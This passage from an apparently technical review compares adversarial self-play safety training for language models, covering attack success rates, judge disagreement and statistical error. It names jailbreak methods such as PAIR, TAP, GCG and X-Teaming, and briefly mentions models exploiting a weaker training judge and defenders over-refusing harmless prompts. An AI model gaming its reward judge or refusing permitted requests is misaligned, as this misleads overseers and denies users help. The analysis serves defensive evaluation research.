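| Liu and colleagues, with supervised data | −4.8 | −3.3 | −0.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, without supervised data | −13.2 | −7.1 | +0.1 |
| Retrained by Paulus and colleagues | −26.0 | −16.8 | −4.5 |

The retrained model lost far more usefulness than either original. Liu and colleagues' training hardly changes the MMLU score, but the retrained model scores 64.8%, close to the 65.5% that Paulus and colleagues measured for the abliterated Llama. Paulus and colleagues may have started self-play from the abliterated model, because the ordinary one often refuses to write attacks. If so, the baseline began without the safeguards that AdvGame's defender had. This is only a guess from one score, but AdvGame's advantage in usefulness over Self-RedTeam on Llama should carry little weight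 until somebody repeats the comparison.

Wen and colleagues likewise used released Self-RedTeam models for Qwen and copied the Llama figures from Liu and colleagues' paper. They also trained MAGIC with a newer judge, Qwen3Guard. When Liu and colleagues switched Self-RedTeam to that judge, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 48.9% to 44.1%. For Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC leads Self-RedTeam by 24 points on that dataset, so the judge might account for about a fifth of the lead.

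Even software versions can affect the results. For vLLM, the program that generates text during training, Wen and colleagues recommend the exact versions they used because other versions change the results.

### An equal-budget test

No single baseline can match the WaltzRL pair on everything, so a convincing test needs several lone-model arms.

| Lone-model arm | What it matches | What stays unequal |
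|---|---|---|
| 8B model, 10,000 prompts | Updates to the model that answers | Prompts, parameters and calls |
| 8B model, 20,000 prompts | Prompts | Updates, parameters and calls |
| Model of about 16B | Trainable parameters | Knowledge and safety before training |
| 8B model that checks and revises its own drafts | Calls per answer | Weights in memory |

If the pair beat all four, extra resources would be unlikely to explain its lead. If it lost only to the self-checking model, the benefit would come from checking, and a developer could get that benefit without a second set of weights.

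In an attacker-defender game, the defender should get the same number of updates and answers in every arm. The researchers should then use the attacker's share of the compute for something useful in the single-agent arm, such as adding disguised prompts from an existing collection. Training longer on plain requests would match the GPU-hours but waste most of them.

Each arm should also get the same number of tuning trials. Suppose ten settings are equally good, but chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the ten will score about 7.7 points higher than a typical one. A group that tries ten settings for its own method and one for the baseline can therefore report a sizeable lead when none exists. Researchers should choose each arm's settings on prompts they don't use in the final test.

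## Do the gains hold against attackers the defender was not trained on?

The gains over untrained models hold against unfamiliar attackers, but their size depends heavily on the attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, joint training cut the success rate of single-message attacks tailored to the finished model by 11% to 84%. For attacks spread over several turns, the cut was only 5% to 10%. It is unclear whether joint training keeps its lead over single-agent safety fine-tuning against these attackers. Liu, Paulus, Wen and their colleagues all ran tailored attacks on their joint systems, but they published no such results for their single-agent or frozen-attacker arms.

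### Why beating the training attacker proves little

A falling attack success rate during training has at least three possible causes. The defender may have become safer in general, it may have learned to resist only this attacker's usual attacks, or the attacker may have got worse.

Liu and colleagues compared two Llama checkpoints from self-play and found that one attacker had begun refusing to write attacks by step 200, while the other had not. An attacker that refuses wins less often, so the training curve can make the defender appear to be improving. Even so, the defender from the checkpoint with the refusing attacker gave harmful answers to 26.2% of WildJailbreak's attacks, against 33.2% for the other checkpoint, though it also answered slightly fewer harmless prompts.

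Wen and colleagues report a test that helps separate the three causes. They gave an untrained attacker and MAGIC's trained attacker one attempt at each of 600 harmful requests from WildJailbreak's test data. The table shows each attacker's success rate in percent.

| Attacker | Against untrained Qwen2.5-7B | Against MAGIC's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.3 | 10.5 |
| Trained in MAGIC | 58.0 | 9.0 |

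The trained attacker was still effective against other models. It scored 21 points higher than the untrained attacker against the untrained Qwen model, and 7 to 17 points higher against Llama, Mistral and Gemini models that were not used in its training. But it did no better than the untrained attacker against the defender it trained with.

MAGIC removes 84% of successful attacks when measured with the training attacker and 72% with the untrained one. The defender therefore learned more than how to resist a single opponent, but the size of the gain depends on the attacker.

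### A scale of attack tests

The tests in these studies differ in how much is new to the defender. The table orders them from weakest to strongest. "The three games" means Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC.

| Test | What is new to the defender | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| The training attacker | At most the seed requests | AdvGame, MAGIC |
| Held-out prompts from the training source | The individual prompts | WildJailbreak, for WaltzRL and the three games |
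| Prompts from another source | The collection, and often the style of disguise | FORTRESS for WaltzRL, WildGuardTest and DAN for the three games |
| Attacks made for other models | The method that produced the attacks | HarmBench's ready-made attacks, for the three games |
| Adaptive attacks on the finished defender | Attacks fitted to this defender's weaknesses | The three games |
| Adaptive attacks on the whole deployed system | Attacks fitted to all its parts together | The three games, which deploy the defender alone |

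Several headline results come from the second row. Zhang and colleagues lead their summary of WaltzRL with fewer harmful answers on WildJailbreak and fewer refusals on OR-Bench, but both datasets supplied training prompts. Their FORTRESS results are better evidence of generalisation. Self-RedTeam's training and test data overlap less, because it trained on only the plain requests from WildJailbreak and had not seen the test set's disguised prompts.

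Liu and colleagues' comparison of self-play with training on a fixed set roughly shows how a joint method's lead changes along the scale. With supervised data, and averaged over their five models, attacks succeeded 24% less often against self-play than against fixed-set training on WildJailbreak and 23% less often on WildGuardTest. The reduction was only 8% on HarmBench's ready-made attacks, and there was almost no difference on DAN. Without supervised data the lead shrank less, from 40% on WildJailbreak to 30% on HarmBench. WildGuardTest may be a less independent test than it looks, since largely the same researchers built it and WildJailbreak.

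Attacks from a new source may still use a tactic the defender met in training. The 300 DAN prompts rely on role play, which MAGIC's attacker learned before the game but Self-RedTeam's attacker hardly used, so the prompts were fairly familiar to MAGIC's defender and new to Self-RedTeam's. In Wen and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC cut DAN's success rate from 32.7% to 4.3%, while Self-RedTeam left it at 32.3%.

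HarmBench's ready-made attacks have a different weakness. They target 22 older open models, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, not Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1. An attack may therefore fail because the defender is robust or because the attack was made for a different model.

### Adaptive attacks on the finished defender

An adaptive attack searches for prompts that work on one particular model, using that model's responses or its weights. The studies use six of them:

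- PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly, and TAP explores several branches at once.
- AutoDAN uses an evolutionary search, and AutoDAN-Turbo uses an agent that accumulates strategies.
- GCG searches with the help of the target's own weights and produces text that people can't read.
- X-Teaming uses planning agents to spread an attack over several turns of conversation.

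These are the published success rates against versions of Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

| Attack | Tested by | Untrained model | Self-RedTeam | Testers' own newer system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Liu and colleagues | 30.5 | 18.5 | – |
| PAIR | Paulus and colleagues | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 (AdvGame) |
| PAIR | Wen and colleagues | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 (MAGIC) |
| TAP | Paulus and colleagues | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 (AdvGame) |
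| TAP | Wen and colleagues | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 (MAGIC) |
| GCG | Paulus and colleagues | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 (AdvGame) |
| GCG | Wen and colleagues | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 (MAGIC) |
| AutoDAN | Liu and colleagues | 55.5 | 33.6 | – |
| AutoDAN | Wen and colleagues | 47.8 | 30.3 | 24.4 (MAGIC) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Wen and colleagues | 75.0 | 66.9 | 54.7 (MAGIC) |
| X-Teaming | Liu and colleagues | 88.0 | 80.0 | – |
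| X-Teaming | Wen and colleagues | 94.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 (MAGIC) |

Every jointly trained model does better than the untrained one in every row, so the gains aren't an artefact of fixed prompt lists, although many attacks still succeed.

The rows can't be used to rank AdvGame against MAGIC, because the three groups got different results even for the same attack and defender. All three tested PAIR against Self-RedTeam, and PAIR's success rate was 39%, 17% and 28% lower than against the untrained model. The same attack can be stronger or weaker depending on how long it runs, which model writes the prompts and who judges the answers.

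AdvGame does best against attacks that resemble those it was trained on. It cuts PAIR's success by 84% and TAP's by 80%, and both use a language model to write readable prompts, as AdvGame's attacker does. It cuts GCG's success by 59%, which leaves it slightly behind Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues say that they aimed only at natural-language attacks and that a filter for improbable text can catch the others. Resemblance to the training attacks can't be the whole explanation, though, because Self-RedTeam shows the opposite pattern in the same tests. It cuts success by 62% on GCG but only 17% on PAIR and TAP.

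Some of these attacks were too weak to test a defender well. When Wen and colleagues gave the untrained Llama-3.1-8B HarmBench's requests without disguise, it gave harmful answers to 26.7% of them. With GCG, the figure was 20.6%. Because GCG did worse than asking directly, MAGIC's 13.4% against GCG on Llama is weak evidence about the defender.

A low attack success rate can come from over-refusal in adaptive tests, as it can on fixed prompts. On Llama, the GRPO version of AdvGame is the most robust in Paulus and colleagues' adaptive tests, with attack success between 4.2% and 9.4%. But it answers only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 69.9% for the main version.

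#### What if the attacker can choose?

A real attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work. Let $S_a$ be the success rate of attack $a$, and $S_{\text{any}}$ the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. However much the attacks overlap,

$$\max_a S_a\ \le\ S_{\text{any}}\ \le\ \min\Big(1,\sum_a S_a\Big)$$

Paulus and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP, GCG and their own trained attacker on the same HarmBench requests. With ten tries per request, their attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the untrained Qwen model, 40.9% against Self-RedTeam and 11.3% against AdvGame. AdvGame's $S_{\text{any}}$ must lie between 25.3%, the highest of the four attacks' success rates against it, and 53.8%, the sum of those rates (7.2 + 10.0 + 25.3 + 11.3). The untrained model's $S_{\text{any}}$ is at least 61.6%.

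So AdvGame is safer than the untrained Qwen model even under the least favourable assumption about overlap. The same reasoning doesn't confirm its lead over Self-RedTeam, whose $S_{\text{any}}$ is at least 40.9%. It also doesn't show that AdvGame is safer than the untrained model for Llama, because their ranges overlap.

#### Conversations of several turns

X-Teaming is the hardest attack in the table to withstand, partly because Wen and colleagues count a request as a success for the attacker if any of ten strategies works. The untrained model withstood all ten strategies on 8 of the 158 requests, the model trained with Self-RedTeam on 16, and the model trained with MAGIC on 23.

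When each strategy is counted separately, the success rates are lower but the gains are similar. Attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time against the untrained model, 50.4% against Self-RedTeam and 43.0% against MAGIC. Self-RedTeam's training rounds consist of one prompt and one answer, which may be why they helped so little in longer conversations. Liu and colleagues' own test used only 50 requests, so their fall from 88% to 80% apparently amounts to four requests. The falls were larger for the other two Qwen sizes, from 88% to 62% for the 3B model and from 76% to 66% for the 14B model.

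The attacking models were also modest. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B for X-Teaming, and Wen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to write prompts for PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo. An attacker in late 2026 can use much stronger models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found more generally that stronger adaptive attacks defeat many published defences that had looked robust in their original tests.

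### Attackers and defenders from different stages

Training curves compare each attacker only with the defender of the same moment. Wen and colleagues' pairings of attackers and defenders from different stages of MAGIC's training, with 320 HarmBench requests as seeds, form a grid of success rates. Such a grid can reveal failures that the curves hide. In this invented example, the entries are success rates in percent:

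| Attacker | Early defender | Middle defender | Late defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 15 |
| Late | 55 | 50 | 30 |

The top row shows that the late defender has forgotten how to resist the early attacker. A training curve would not show this, because it would follow only the diagonal, 50, 40, 30, which suggests steady progress. If the attacker returned to its early methods, the defender might relearn the old defence and lose the new one, and the two could cycle indefinitely. If the defender were really improving, attack success rates would fall, or at least not rise, from left to right in every row.

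Wen and colleagues do not mention old weaknesses returning in MAGIC's grid. They conclude that the contest between attacker and defender gradually settles into an equilibrium, but all the attackers in the grid come from a single training run. The contest would also settle if those attackers had stopped finding new attacks.

At equilibrium, no attacker could do better against the final defender $D$ than the one it trained with. Writing $S(A,D)$ for attacker $A$'s success rate, the distance from equilibrium on the attacker's side is

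$$\max_A S(A,D)-S(A_{\text{train}},D)$$

Nobody can test every possible attacker, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on how often the best attacker would succeed. MAGIC's own attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time against the Qwen2.5-7B defender, while AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 54.7% of the time. The tests used different requests, and AutoDAN-Turbo had many more attempts, so the gap under matched conditions is probably smaller than 46 points. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with a defender near equilibrium.

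AdvGame's Qwen defender seems to do about as well against unfamiliar attackers as against the one it trained with, at least when the attacks are readable. AdvGame's own attacker succeeded on 11.3% of HarmBench requests, slightly more than TAP or PAIR did. GCG, which can use unreadable text, succeeded on 25.3%, at least 14 points more than any of the others.

A more direct test would train a new attacker from scratch against the frozen final defender. If the new attacker soon found many successful attacks, the earlier stability would have come from the old attacker's limits. Testing the final defender against every saved attacker would take even less compute and would at least detect forgetting.

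### Attacking a cooperating pair

For the three games, attacking the defender means attacking the whole published system. An operator who adds other protections, such as a guardrail that co-evolves with attackers, as in *DARWIN* (July 2026), would need to test the defender and those protections together.

WaltzRL has not yet been tested against adaptive attacks. It deploys a conversation agent and a feedback agent together, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this forces an attacker to get past both. That is true when the conversation agent drafts a harmful answer, because the feedback agent can still catch it. But the pair can also fail when the draft is a correct refusal, because the feedback agent may mistake it for an over-refusal and give advice that leads to a harmful revision.

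Let $d$ be the chance that the draft is harmful, $m$ the chance that a harmful draft leads to a harmful final answer, and $s$ the chance that a safe draft is revised into a harmful one. The pair's attack success rate is

$$dm+(1-d)s$$

The untrained Llama model gave no harmful answers by itself on StrongREJECT, so the second term must account for nearly all of the untrained pair's failures there. If a filter such as Llama Guard replaced the feedback agent, $s$ would be zero.

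Training nearly eliminated these failures, but an adaptive attacker would search for the rare prompts on which $m$ or $s$ is high instead of drawing from a fixed list. Both agents started as copies of the same model, so a prompt that misleads one may well mislead the other. A fair test would let the attacker adjust its prompts based on the pair's final answers, and would count both kinds of failure. The results could show that the second agent makes the system much harder to break, as Zhang and colleagues expect, or that it gives attackers something extra to exploit.

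### The comparison nobody has tested adaptively

The adaptive results above compare joint systems with untrained models, with each other and with defences added at inference time, but omit the baselines that matter most for judging joint training. Liu and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on untrained and self-play models but not on Defender-Only. Paulus and colleagues scored their fixed-attacker version only on fixed prompts. Wen and colleagues left the no-game and frozen-attacker defenders out of their adaptive results.

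This limits the earlier finding that a fixed attacker preserves most of AdvGame's safety gain. If an attacker that keeps learning helps mainly by exposing weaknesses a fixed one would miss, its advantage might show up only when another attacker searches for those weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-Red results suggest this, though only for prompt injection.

The closest thing to a single-model baseline is Self-Eval, in which an untrained model screens its own answers and blocks those it considers harmful. Wen and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, are surprisingly close:

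| Attack | Untrained model | Self-Eval | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 26.7 | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| PAIR | 37.2 | 21.6 | 20.9 |
| TAP | 45.9 | 28.1 | 24.7 |
| AutoDAN | 34.7 | 23.4 | 20.3 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 59.7 | 35.3 | 26.6 |

Across the four attacks, Self-Eval achieves 74 to 96% of MAGIC's reduction in attack success rate without any training, though it needs an extra model call for every answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, it achieves less than half of MAGIC's reduction against PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN, and AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate rises from 75.0% to 89.1%. Since Self-Eval can only block answers, that rise must come from the attack finding different prompts in the two runs. The results of adaptive searches can therefore vary a good deal from one defender to the next for reasons unrelated to safety.

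Filling the gap would require no new training, because the researchers have already trained the missing arms. They would need to run each attack from scratch on every arm, with the same number of attempts. Reusing prompts found against the joint model would not be enough, because those prompts were not made to attack the other arms.

The test should also include adaptive attacks that search for harmless requests the defender refuses. The published adaptive results covered here all concern harmful requests, which favours defenders that refuse anything elaborate. MAGIC's no-game defender refuses half of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts, so it might look excellent under PAIR or TAP.

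## Are the reported differences larger than judge error and chance?

The largest reported differences are larger than judge error and chance would explain. Self-RedTeam reduced attack success on most sets of disguised requests when scored by each of three different judges. On WildJailbreak, it also beat training on a fixed set in every model tested, which would rarely happen by chance. Many smaller differences are much less certain. A lead of two to five points on a few hundred prompts is often within sampling error, and the papers on AdvGame and MAGIC report no repeated training runs.

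### How a judge can distort a comparison

Suppose a judge model catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones. If the true attack success rate is $p$, the judge will report

$$m=sp+f(1-p)$$

With invented values of $s=0.9$ and $f=0.05$, true rates of 20% and 10% are measured as 22% and 13.5%, so a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. A judge with the same false-positive and false-negative rates in both arms can shrink a real difference but can't create one.

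Training can change the judge's error rate. Suppose a trained model still gives harmful answers 20% of the time, but in a style that the judge detects only half the time. The measured rate falls from 22% to 14%, although the actual rate hasn't changed. This is most likely when the same judge supplied the training reward, because reinforcement learning reinforces any answer that scores well, including harmful answers that the judge misses.

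Liu and colleagues use WildGuard for both training and most of their tests, and Wen and colleagues mostly use Qwen3Guard for both. Paulus and colleagues use different judges for training and testing, which is safer. They train with Qwen or Llama judges and test with GPT-4o. When they replaced their 32-billion-parameter training judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, training rewards rose, and they suspect the models were exploiting the weaker judge.

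If a joint arm and a single-agent arm both learn from the judge that later tests them, much of the distortion should cancel out when they are compared, unless one arm learns to exploit more of the judge's errors. The distortion is less likely to cancel in comparisons between research groups, since each group's system may have learned from a different judge.

A judge can also favour one arm even if it was not used to train either. Chen and colleagues found that a second judge marked terse refusals as harmful, which shifted their comparison by about five points. Such a judge penalises the arm that gives terser refusals.

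### One system under three judges

Three groups tested Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B with different judges, which makes it a natural experiment. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after training. The HarmBench and WildGuardTest rows cover only disguised requests.

| Test | Liu and colleagues, WildGuard | Wen and colleagues, Qwen3Guard | Paulus and colleagues, GPT-4o |
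|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 70.1 → 44.2 | 69.6 → 41.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 | 36.5 → 25.5 | 38.6 → 22.0 |
| HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 36.3 → 23.7 | 31.6 → 16.8 |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 32.7 → 32.3 | 36.3 → 36.3 |

On the first three tests, attack success falls by 41 to 43% under WildGuard, 30 to 37% under Qwen3Guard and 41 to 47% under GPT-4o. The improvement is about as large under GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, as under WildGuard, the training judge. Overfitting to WildGuard therefore can't explain most of the gain on these tests.

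The absolute rates are much less stable. The untrained model, with the same weights, scores 86.4% on WildJailbreak in one paper and about 70% in the other two, probably mainly because of the judge. When Wen and colleagues switched to WildGuard for Llama-3.1-8B to match the original paper, the untrained model scored 65.9%, close to Liu and colleagues' 67.5%.

DAN is harder to explain. The original paper reports a fall of 17 points, while the other two groups find almost no change. There are at least three possible causes:

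- **Different prompts.** This is unlikely. All three groups built on the same public test suite. When two of them used the same judge on the untrained Llama, their DAN scores were 54.0% and 51.7%.
- **A different trained model.** This is possible. The outside groups tested a released model, whereas the original figure for Qwen2.5-7B is an average over three runs. The released model could be unusually weak on DAN. It is unlikely to be the version trained without supervised data, because it kept its AlpacaEval win rate and that version did not.
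- **The judge.** WildGuard may accept some role-play answers that the other judges call harmful. Overfitting isn't necessary for this. Liu and colleagues also trained a model with Qwen3Guard as the judge, and it scored 21.1% on DAN, almost the same as the model trained with WildGuard.

Scoring the released model's answers to the DAN prompts with all three judges would show whether the judges disagree. Until somebody does that, the reported improvement on DAN is doubtful.

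Small changes in usefulness don't replicate well either. After Self-RedTeam training, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance on XSTest rises by 1.2 points in the original paper, falls by 3.6 in Wen and colleagues' test and rises by 0.4 in Paulus and colleagues'. Its AlpacaEval win rate changes by +1.5, +0.5 and −1.3 points, respectively. This version of Self-RedTeam probably has little effect on either measure for this model.

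### When judges disagree about trained models

A judge's name isn't enough to identify how a group measured harm. These are the published attack success rates on HarmBench's undisguised requests for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

| Model | Qwen3Guard, Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o, Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o, Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.0 | 25.6 | 11.9 |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7 | 19.4 | 3.8 |
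| MAGIC | 1.9 | 13.4 | – |

In Wen and colleagues' tests, the two judges give similar results for the untrained model but very different results for the trained ones. MAGIC reduces harmful answers by 92% as judged by Qwen3Guard, which supplied MAGIC's training reward, and by 48% as judged by GPT-4o.

Overfitting to Qwen3Guard, the model's own training judge, may explain part of this, but not all of it. Self-RedTeam's score rises by even more points when GPT-4o is the judge, and the original Self-RedTeam recipe used WildGuard. The two guard models may make some of the same mistakes, or the two test programs may have gotten different answers from the same model.

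Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's finer scale, which runs from 0 to 5. But they count an attack as successful only at 5, so GPT-4o must be giving its highest harm score to many of the trained models' answers. To check the judges, they had both judges score the untrained model's answers, and the two flagged 25.6% and 24.1% of them. These similar rates don't show that the judges flagged the same answers, and in principle they could have disagreed on almost half of them. The check also leaves out the trained models' answers, which are the ones in dispute.

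The results differ just as much when both papers use GPT-4o as the judge. Self-RedTeam scores 19.4% in one paper and 3.8% in the other, and even the untrained model's score differs by a factor of two. The judge's instructions, the threshold for harm and how the researchers prompt the tested model can evidently matter as much as the choice of judge.

### Liu and colleagues' replies to the overfitting charge

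Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their gains reflect overfitting to WildGuard, and give three replies.

Their best reply is that a model trained with Qwen3Guard still does well when WildGuard is the judge, beating the WildGuard-trained version on eight of 11 measures. If training with WildGuard gave a model a large unfair advantage under that judge, the WildGuard-trained version should have done better. However, both judges are safety classifiers, so this test would miss any errors they share.

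Other judges scored the adaptive attacks. A HarmBench classifier based on Llama 2 scored PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o scored X-Teaming. Attack success was lower after self-play than for the untrained model in all nine combinations of attack and model size. This is good evidence that self-play improves on the untrained model, but these tests didn't include the fixed-set defender, so they can't confirm self-play's lead over single-agent training.

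Liu and colleagues' weakest reply is that XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench use predefined labels instead of a guard model. These tests still depend on a judge, because the labels can show whether a prompt is harmful but not whether the model refused it. The paper's appendix describes sending the answers to a harmfulness or refusal classifier. That classifier receives only the first 512 tokens of an answer, so it would miss any harm that comes later. The reported improvement also isn't universal, since the official Llama's rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT falls from 97.1% to 95.8%.

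The outside tests are better evidence than any of these replies, at least for the gain over the untrained model. Nobody has published a similar re-evaluation of the fixed-set defender, though it would only require running another judge on the defender's saved answers.

### Chance in the choice of prompts

Even a perfect judge would give slightly different scores on different samples of prompts. If a model fails on a share $p$ of $n$ independently drawn prompts, the standard error of that share is

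$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the difference between two models, the approximate standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

About 95% of the time, chance moves the measured difference by less than 1.96 standard errors.

Self-play's lead over the fixed set on Qwen2.5-14B easily survives this test. With supervised data, attack success on WildJailbreak is 50.5% for the fixed set and 37.2% for self-play. The test has 2,000 harmful prompts, so

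$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.505\times0.495+0.372\times0.628}{2000}}\approx 1.6\text{ points}$$

The difference is 13.3 points, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 16.

Self-RedTeam's improvement against X-Teaming on Qwen2.5-7B does not survive. Attack success fell from 88% to 80%, but the test used only 50 harmful requests:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.88\times0.12+0.80\times0.20}{50}}\approx 7.3\text{ points}$$

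The interval runs from a 6-point increase in attack success to a 22-point fall.

This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, although both models received the same requests. Comparing the answers request by request is usually more precise, but chance could still explain this difference. In the most favorable case, four requests changed from success to failure and none changed the other way. Chance alone would produce a split this one-sided, in either direction, one time in eight. The 26-point fall for the 3-billion-parameter model is hard to attribute to chance, even with 50 requests.

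The table applies the same calculation to several comparisons from earlier sections. The numbers of prompts for WildJailbreak, DAN and XSTest come from Wen and colleagues' appendix, and I assume that the other groups used the same numbers.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Prompts | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaltzRL and the model trained alone, WildJailbreak attacks | 8.6 | 2,000 | ±1.7 |
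| WaltzRL and the model trained alone, OR-Bench refusals | 2.0 | about 1,000 | ±2.7 |
| AdvGame with learning and fixed attackers, WildJailbreak attacks | 8.1 | 2,000 | ±2.0 |
| AdvGame with learning and fixed attackers, DAN attacks | 4.7 | 300 | ±5.3 |
| MAGIC with learning and frozen attackers, WildJailbreak attacks | 7.1 | 2,000 | ±2.3 |
| MAGIC with learning and frozen attackers, XSTest compliance | 13.3 | 250 | ±5.6 |

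WaltzRL's lead in safety is well outside the margin of error. Its lead in over-refusal is not, and it comes entirely from OR-Bench, so it may only reflect the choice of prompts. In AdvGame, the benefit of a learning attacker is clear on WildJailbreak but uncertain on DAN. In MAGIC, the increases in harmful answers and in compliance are both larger than sampling error.

### Chance in training

A larger test set doesn't reduce random variation between training runs. Two runs of the same recipe can produce different models because the order of prompts and the sampled answers can differ. Testing one model on 2,000 prompts measures that model precisely but gives little information about what another run would produce.

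Liu and colleagues give the most information about this of the three groups. Their training curves and their comparison of training judges each average three runs. For the abliterated Llama, they tested eight checkpoints per method. Their main tables don't say how many trained models each figure covers, but some figures must be averages. For example, WildJailbreak has 250 harmless test prompts, so the 96.9% compliance reported for self-play on Qwen2.5-14B would be 242.25 prompts, which isn't a whole number.

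They report average attack success on WildJailbreak of 24.0 ± 8.1% and average benign compliance of 80.6 ± 7.1% over eight self-play checkpoints. Their text attributes these figures to the official Llama, but the averages match their results for the abliterated version. If the second number in each pair is a standard deviation, attack success in a single run could easily be eight points above or below the average.

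This makes the Qwen2.5-14B result less certain than the prompt calculation suggests. If its runs varied as much as the abliterated Llama's, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 11.5 points, nearly as large as the 13.3-point lead. With three runs per arm, the standard error would be 6.6 points, about half the lead.

The lead is more convincing in the abliterated Llama, where self-play scores 24.0% and the fixed set 43.2%. With eight models per arm, the 19-point gap is almost five standard errors if both arms vary equally. Liu and colleagues say that the fixed-set models vary more, but even if their standard deviation were twice that of the self-play models, the gap would be three standard errors.

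Self-play has lower attack success than the fixed set on WildJailbreak in all five models, both with and without supervised data. If these ten comparisons were independent and decided only by training luck, self-play would have lower attack success in all ten about once in 1,024 tries. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the direction of the result. The difference in training prompts is still a good explanation, because only self-play trained on disguised requests.

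Run-to-run variation may also explain part of the usefulness lost when Paulus and colleagues retrained Self-RedTeam on Llama. Their model complied with 72.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. If they started from the abliterated Llama, this result should be compared with 80.6 ± 7.1%, and it is only about one standard deviation lower.

The AlpacaEval win rate fell 14 points from that of the abliterated Llama, which is harder to attribute to chance. In the original paper, the abliterated model lost about 3 points with supervised data and about 9 without it. Leaving out that data could therefore explain much of the fall, but Paulus and colleagues don't say whether they left it out.

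Bullwinkel and colleagues also repeated their training, and the results for AdvGRPO varied widely between runs. The same could be true of MAGIC. Wen and colleagues report two WildJailbreak attack success rates for its Llama defender, 14.7% and 28.1%. WildGuard was the judge for the higher figure and apparently for the lower one too, and the untrained model's scores are identical in both tables. The 13-point gap is far larger than sampling error on 2,000 prompts. The tables might describe different training runs, or one might contain a mistake. Either way, the gap is nearly twice the 7-point difference between the learning and frozen attackers on Qwen2.5-7B.

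The number of runs a fair test needs depends on how large a difference it should detect. For a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each arm and a true difference of $\delta$, the usual approximation for an 80% chance of a significant result is

$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\quad\text{runs per arm}$$

With $\sigma=8.1$ points, a study would need about six runs per arm to detect a 13-point difference and about 41 to detect a 5-point one. Six runs are feasible for models of this size, since a Self-RedTeam run takes a few hours on four GPUs. Forty-one would be expensive for most groups, so they may do better to find a more stable training method before trying to measure a 5-point difference.
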